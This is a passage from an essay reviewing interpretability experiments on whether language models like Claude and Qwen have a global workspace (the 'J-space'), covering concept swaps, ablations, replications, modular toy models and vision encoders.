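The experiment that bears most directly on specialized processing gave the model a passage in Spanish without stating the language. Gurnee and colleagues then posed several tasks that all depend on it. While the model processed the question, they exchanged the weights of the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". If the weights are c₁ and c₂ and the vectors v₁ and v₂, the new activation is

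h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) v₁ + (c₁ − c₂) v₂

With weights of 5 for Spanish and 1 for French, this subtracts 4v₁ and adds 4v₂. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The results for one passage were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
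| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the exchange on nearly every trial. The exchange had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the foreign sentence.

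"Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings about equally often in every task, including those that did not depend on it. Finding a concept in the J-space therefore doesn't show that the task uses the J-space, just as finding that a unit responds selectively to language doesn't show that the model needs the unit.

The exchange did not change the passage, so attention heads could still pick up the language from the Spanish words when the model continued the text. They could also have done so when the model named the language, but its answer changed with the exchange. The two tasks evidently use different representations of the same fact.

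The experiment does not identify what keeps the model writing Spanish. Language-specific neurons are an obvious candidate, because changing their activity can change the language of an answer without changing its content. If they are responsible, ablating the Spanish ones should stop the model from continuing in Spanish but not from naming the language. Together with the exchange, that result would be a double dissociation between writing a language and naming it.

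### Line lengths and parts of speech

To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this count enters the J-space with three tasks on the same passage. They also swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties.

When the model continued the text, it broke the line at about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens's readings. The exchange did not move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The exchange changed that answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the exchange changed the answer from F to S. The general pattern was the same in eleven passages.

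Swapping the numbers in the J-space did not move the line break, but this adds little evidence because there were hardly any there to swap. Their scarcity is better evidence, because the lens does find such counts when the question requires them. The model must therefore normally keep the count in some other form.

A test of grammar gave a similar result. One passage stopped where the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the readings. When asked for the word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model's answer fit the grammar in both cases, but the category entered the J-space only when the question explicitly asked for it.

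These results don't quite meet Baars's test, because the model can report the count and the part of speech when asked. People can also learn to name the parts of speech, but they cannot report how they parse. Dehaene and Naccache point to a closer parallel in earlier research on Claude. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model gave an explanation that had little to do with how it had reached the sum. It could report the result of the process but not the process itself, which is how Baars described syntax.

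### Ablating the J-space

Exchanging single words tests one piece of information at a time. To test more generally what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the intact model's ten most probable output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

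Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near perfect to near zero, but the model continued to write fluently, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that changed often required the model to infer something unstated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the ablated model gave a plausible but generic continuation.

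In a set of 14 tasks, even heavy ablation had almost no effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, judged whether a sentence was acceptable or a review was positive, extracted an answer from a passage, or found the odd one out. But its performance on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. General damage would not easily explain this uneven result, since it should also have affected the multiple-choice questions.

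School mathematics problems were more resistant when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model relying less on the J-space to hold intermediate results when it can write them down.

The ablation impaired reasoning but spared language, which the localizer experiments had not shown. This is still only a single dissociation, because ablating language-selective units disabled every task posed in words, including reasoning tasks.

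Tasks spared by the ablation may still rely on J-lens vectors, because about 25 are typically active and the ablation removed only ten. Answer format may also affect which tasks are spared. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. This fits the MMLU result, but performance on trivia questions, which also ask for facts, fell sharply. In MMLU the model chooses among given answers, whereas in the trivia test it has to produce the answer itself. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that promote words, so removing them could make it harder for the model to produce words as well as to reason.

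Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need it. But then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify tasks as automatic or not in advance, for example by how often they occur in training.

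Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test that comes closer to this. Humans can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap, but they need awareness if a second or two separates them. An equivalent for Claude is a set of word sequences in which those starting with "violin" always end with "river", with a varying number of other words between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired predictions across longer gaps but not those with no gap. Human experiments, not the model's behaviour, determined which condition should count as automatic.

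### Automatic processing and separate processors

The experiments show that Claude carries out some computations without routing them through the representations it reports from, but not that separate processors carry them out. Gurnee and colleagues write that a transformer has "no obviously separable input processors". At least nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space, and it could come from hundreds of independent systems or from one mass of overlapping circuits.

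The J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry the model's other representations, so one can't separate it from them by listing units. Zeroing a unit of the residual stream would normally disturb representations both inside and outside the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache list the model's lack of dedicated workspace units among its notable differences from the brain, where they think physical constraints favoured dedicated cells. They add that, based on recent recordings, the prefrontal cortex may also use overlapping codes, and they consider such details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. Processors that share units would still need to work largely independently, and the J-space experiments did not test whether they do.

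### What broadcast means without modules

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace in the sense of global workspace theory, which serves a set of specialized modules. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive for the second.

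The second and third claims differ mainly over whether there are modules, which affects what "broadcast" can mean. In the traditional theory, the workspace sends its contents to every module. Many computations inside a module may not use those contents, but each belongs to a system that receives them. If a language model's circuits don't form modules, many of them may neither receive the contents nor belong to a system that does. Butlin and his coauthors therefore doubt that the J-space coordinates the rest of the model as a traditional workspace would.

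Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors have broad influence. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. A small set of attention heads also specializes in copying J-space contents from one position to another. When the researchers ablated these heads (the top 1% in the relevant layers), the rate at which the model reported an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. The ablation changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

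These heads are among the better candidates for separate, specialized parts, but their function is to distribute the workspace's contents, so in the theory's terms they belong to the workspace and are not processors. Butlin and his coauthors add that the scores used to identify the heads are averages, so individual heads may copy only fragments of the J-space. They also point out that searching for directions with large effects on the output will tend to find directions with wide influence.

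Broadcast also works unevenly. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses because it covers only single tokens.

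Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suggests how such a divide could arise. If many circuits use the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction for "basketball". But if only one circuit uses another's output, the two can use a direction of their own. Nanda presents this as reasoning from first principles, not as a finding. If he is right, some of the communication between circuits outside the J-space resembles the pairwise architecture that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast with a global workspace.

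Nanda also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables, such as "spider" or "21", from methods that find the algorithms that compute them. The Jacobian lens mostly finds variables. It can show that a count of characters has entered the J-space, but not whether an independent counter produced it. To identify processors, researchers would have to combine the lens with methods such as circuit analysis and apply those methods to the computations that bypass the J-space.

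### Replication in an open model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over 25 short prompts. Swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the lens's readings. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words also replicated. The layers divided into bands less cleanly than in Claude, and experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, perhaps because of the model's limits or mistakes in the replication.

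On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate fact worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. This may be because the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, in which case swapping "France" would change the answer without any second step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate fact took effect at clearly earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda could not rule it out in Qwen, and suspects that the questions were too easy.

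Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but he takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. He does not list the Spanish-to-French exchange, the line counts or the ablation of the J-space among his replications, so they add little to the evidence about what runs outside the workspace.

The same group did find a possible link between the workspace and specialized routines. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens's readings for ambiguous sentences, such as puns or unexpected lines of verse. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognize puns and to continue poems in rhyme. The phrases may trigger a routine for interpreting the sentence, much as a workspace is supposed to recruit processors.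 But the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and the phrases might only accompany confusion.

### Testing who does the computing

Modules in a system with a workspace may not use what it broadcasts. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small language models with four modules to test this. One module could read only facts about who held which object, and another only facts about where each person was. The other two had no facts and only competed for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module had to learn from the workspace who held the football.

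Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu took the message about the football's holder from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and inserted it into the first. There are three possible outcomes:

| What the location module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on an answer computed elsewhere | Kitchen |
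| Combines "Bill" with its own facts | Hospital |

With the message inserted, 97% of answers in the four main models were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4% without it. Restoring only the location module's original memory queries undid the effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message therefore worked by changing which fact the module looked up. This matches the theory, in which a processor uses the workspace by applying its own knowledge to what another processor has made available.

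But having modules and a workspace did not guarantee this result. He and Wu trained two models, differing only in their data, in a variant where the module that sent the message could read all the facts. In one model, the location module received scrambled facts during training. That model learned to pass on finished answers, and did so in 511 of 512 cases. The other model combined the message with its own facts in all 512. Both models failed when the workspace was switched off, so the researchers could not have distinguished them by ablation alone.

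Two other models bypassed the broadcast almost completely. They also had four modules and a competitive workspace, but one module could read all the facts, and the output could draw directly on the workspace. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. The module with all the facts did the whole computation, although someone looking only at the design would have concluded that four modules were sharing their results.

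A large transformer has more than enough capacity for such bypasses. He and Wu prevented them by dividing the facts between modules and blocking the direct path from the workspace to the output. In an ordinary transformer, every part of a block can read the whole residual stream, and the output comes from the same stream. The France-to-China exchange resembles their test in that the model has to combine "China" with its knowledge of capitals to answer "Beijing", but it doesn't show that the knowledge belongs to a separate module.

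He and Wu also found that ablation can fail to reveal a workspace that a model uses. They gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them to work without the workspace half the time. Switching the workspace off then made the models miss only 22 and 6 more answers out of 512, yet inserting a message into it changed 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" kind. Similarly, if Claude can still do a task after its J-space is ablated, it may still use the J-space for that task when it is available. The Spanish-to-French exchange is better evidence of automatic processing in this respect, because it replaced the information instead of removing it.

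He and Wu applied part of their test to an ordinary pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5 1.5B, at a point where they already knew what information was being passed. The model generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. When they inserted the representation of another name, the number of answers that combined that name with the original table rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. They propose the J-space as the next target.

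### Separate encoders for images

Vision-language models have a separate input processor by design. A vision encoder turns the patches of an image into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the Jacobian lens to both parts. For the encoder, they computed how a small change to a patch's vector affects the language model's final states, so they could read images and text in the same vocabulary.

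At first, the readings for images were mostly uninformative words such as "photo" and "image". After subtracting the average vector for ordinary photographs, Huang and Wang could often read the name of the object. They also put 100 questions to Qwen3-VL-8B, with the evidence in an image, a sentence, both or neither. Evidence in either form made the right concept easier to read just before the answer. In one example about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked ninth among all tokens without evidence and first with the image, the sentence or both.

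Readings taken just before an answer are weak evidence of a workspace, since the model is about to write the word anyway. The interventions are more informative. Changing a concept's representation could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning, and affect more than one kind of later reasoning. When Huang and Wang followed a model through training, concepts became readable early, but the model could reliably select the concept relevant to the question only later. They found similar functions in several families of models, though those models organize them differently.

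Like the encoders in Topo-Omni, the vision encoder comes close to being a processor in the strict sense. It finishes processing the image before the model combines the image with the question, so the question cannot influence it. However, it doesn't take part in the two-way exchange that Baars described, because it sends information to the language model and receives nothing back. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could still accept such a module, because they don't require every module to receive the workspace's contents.
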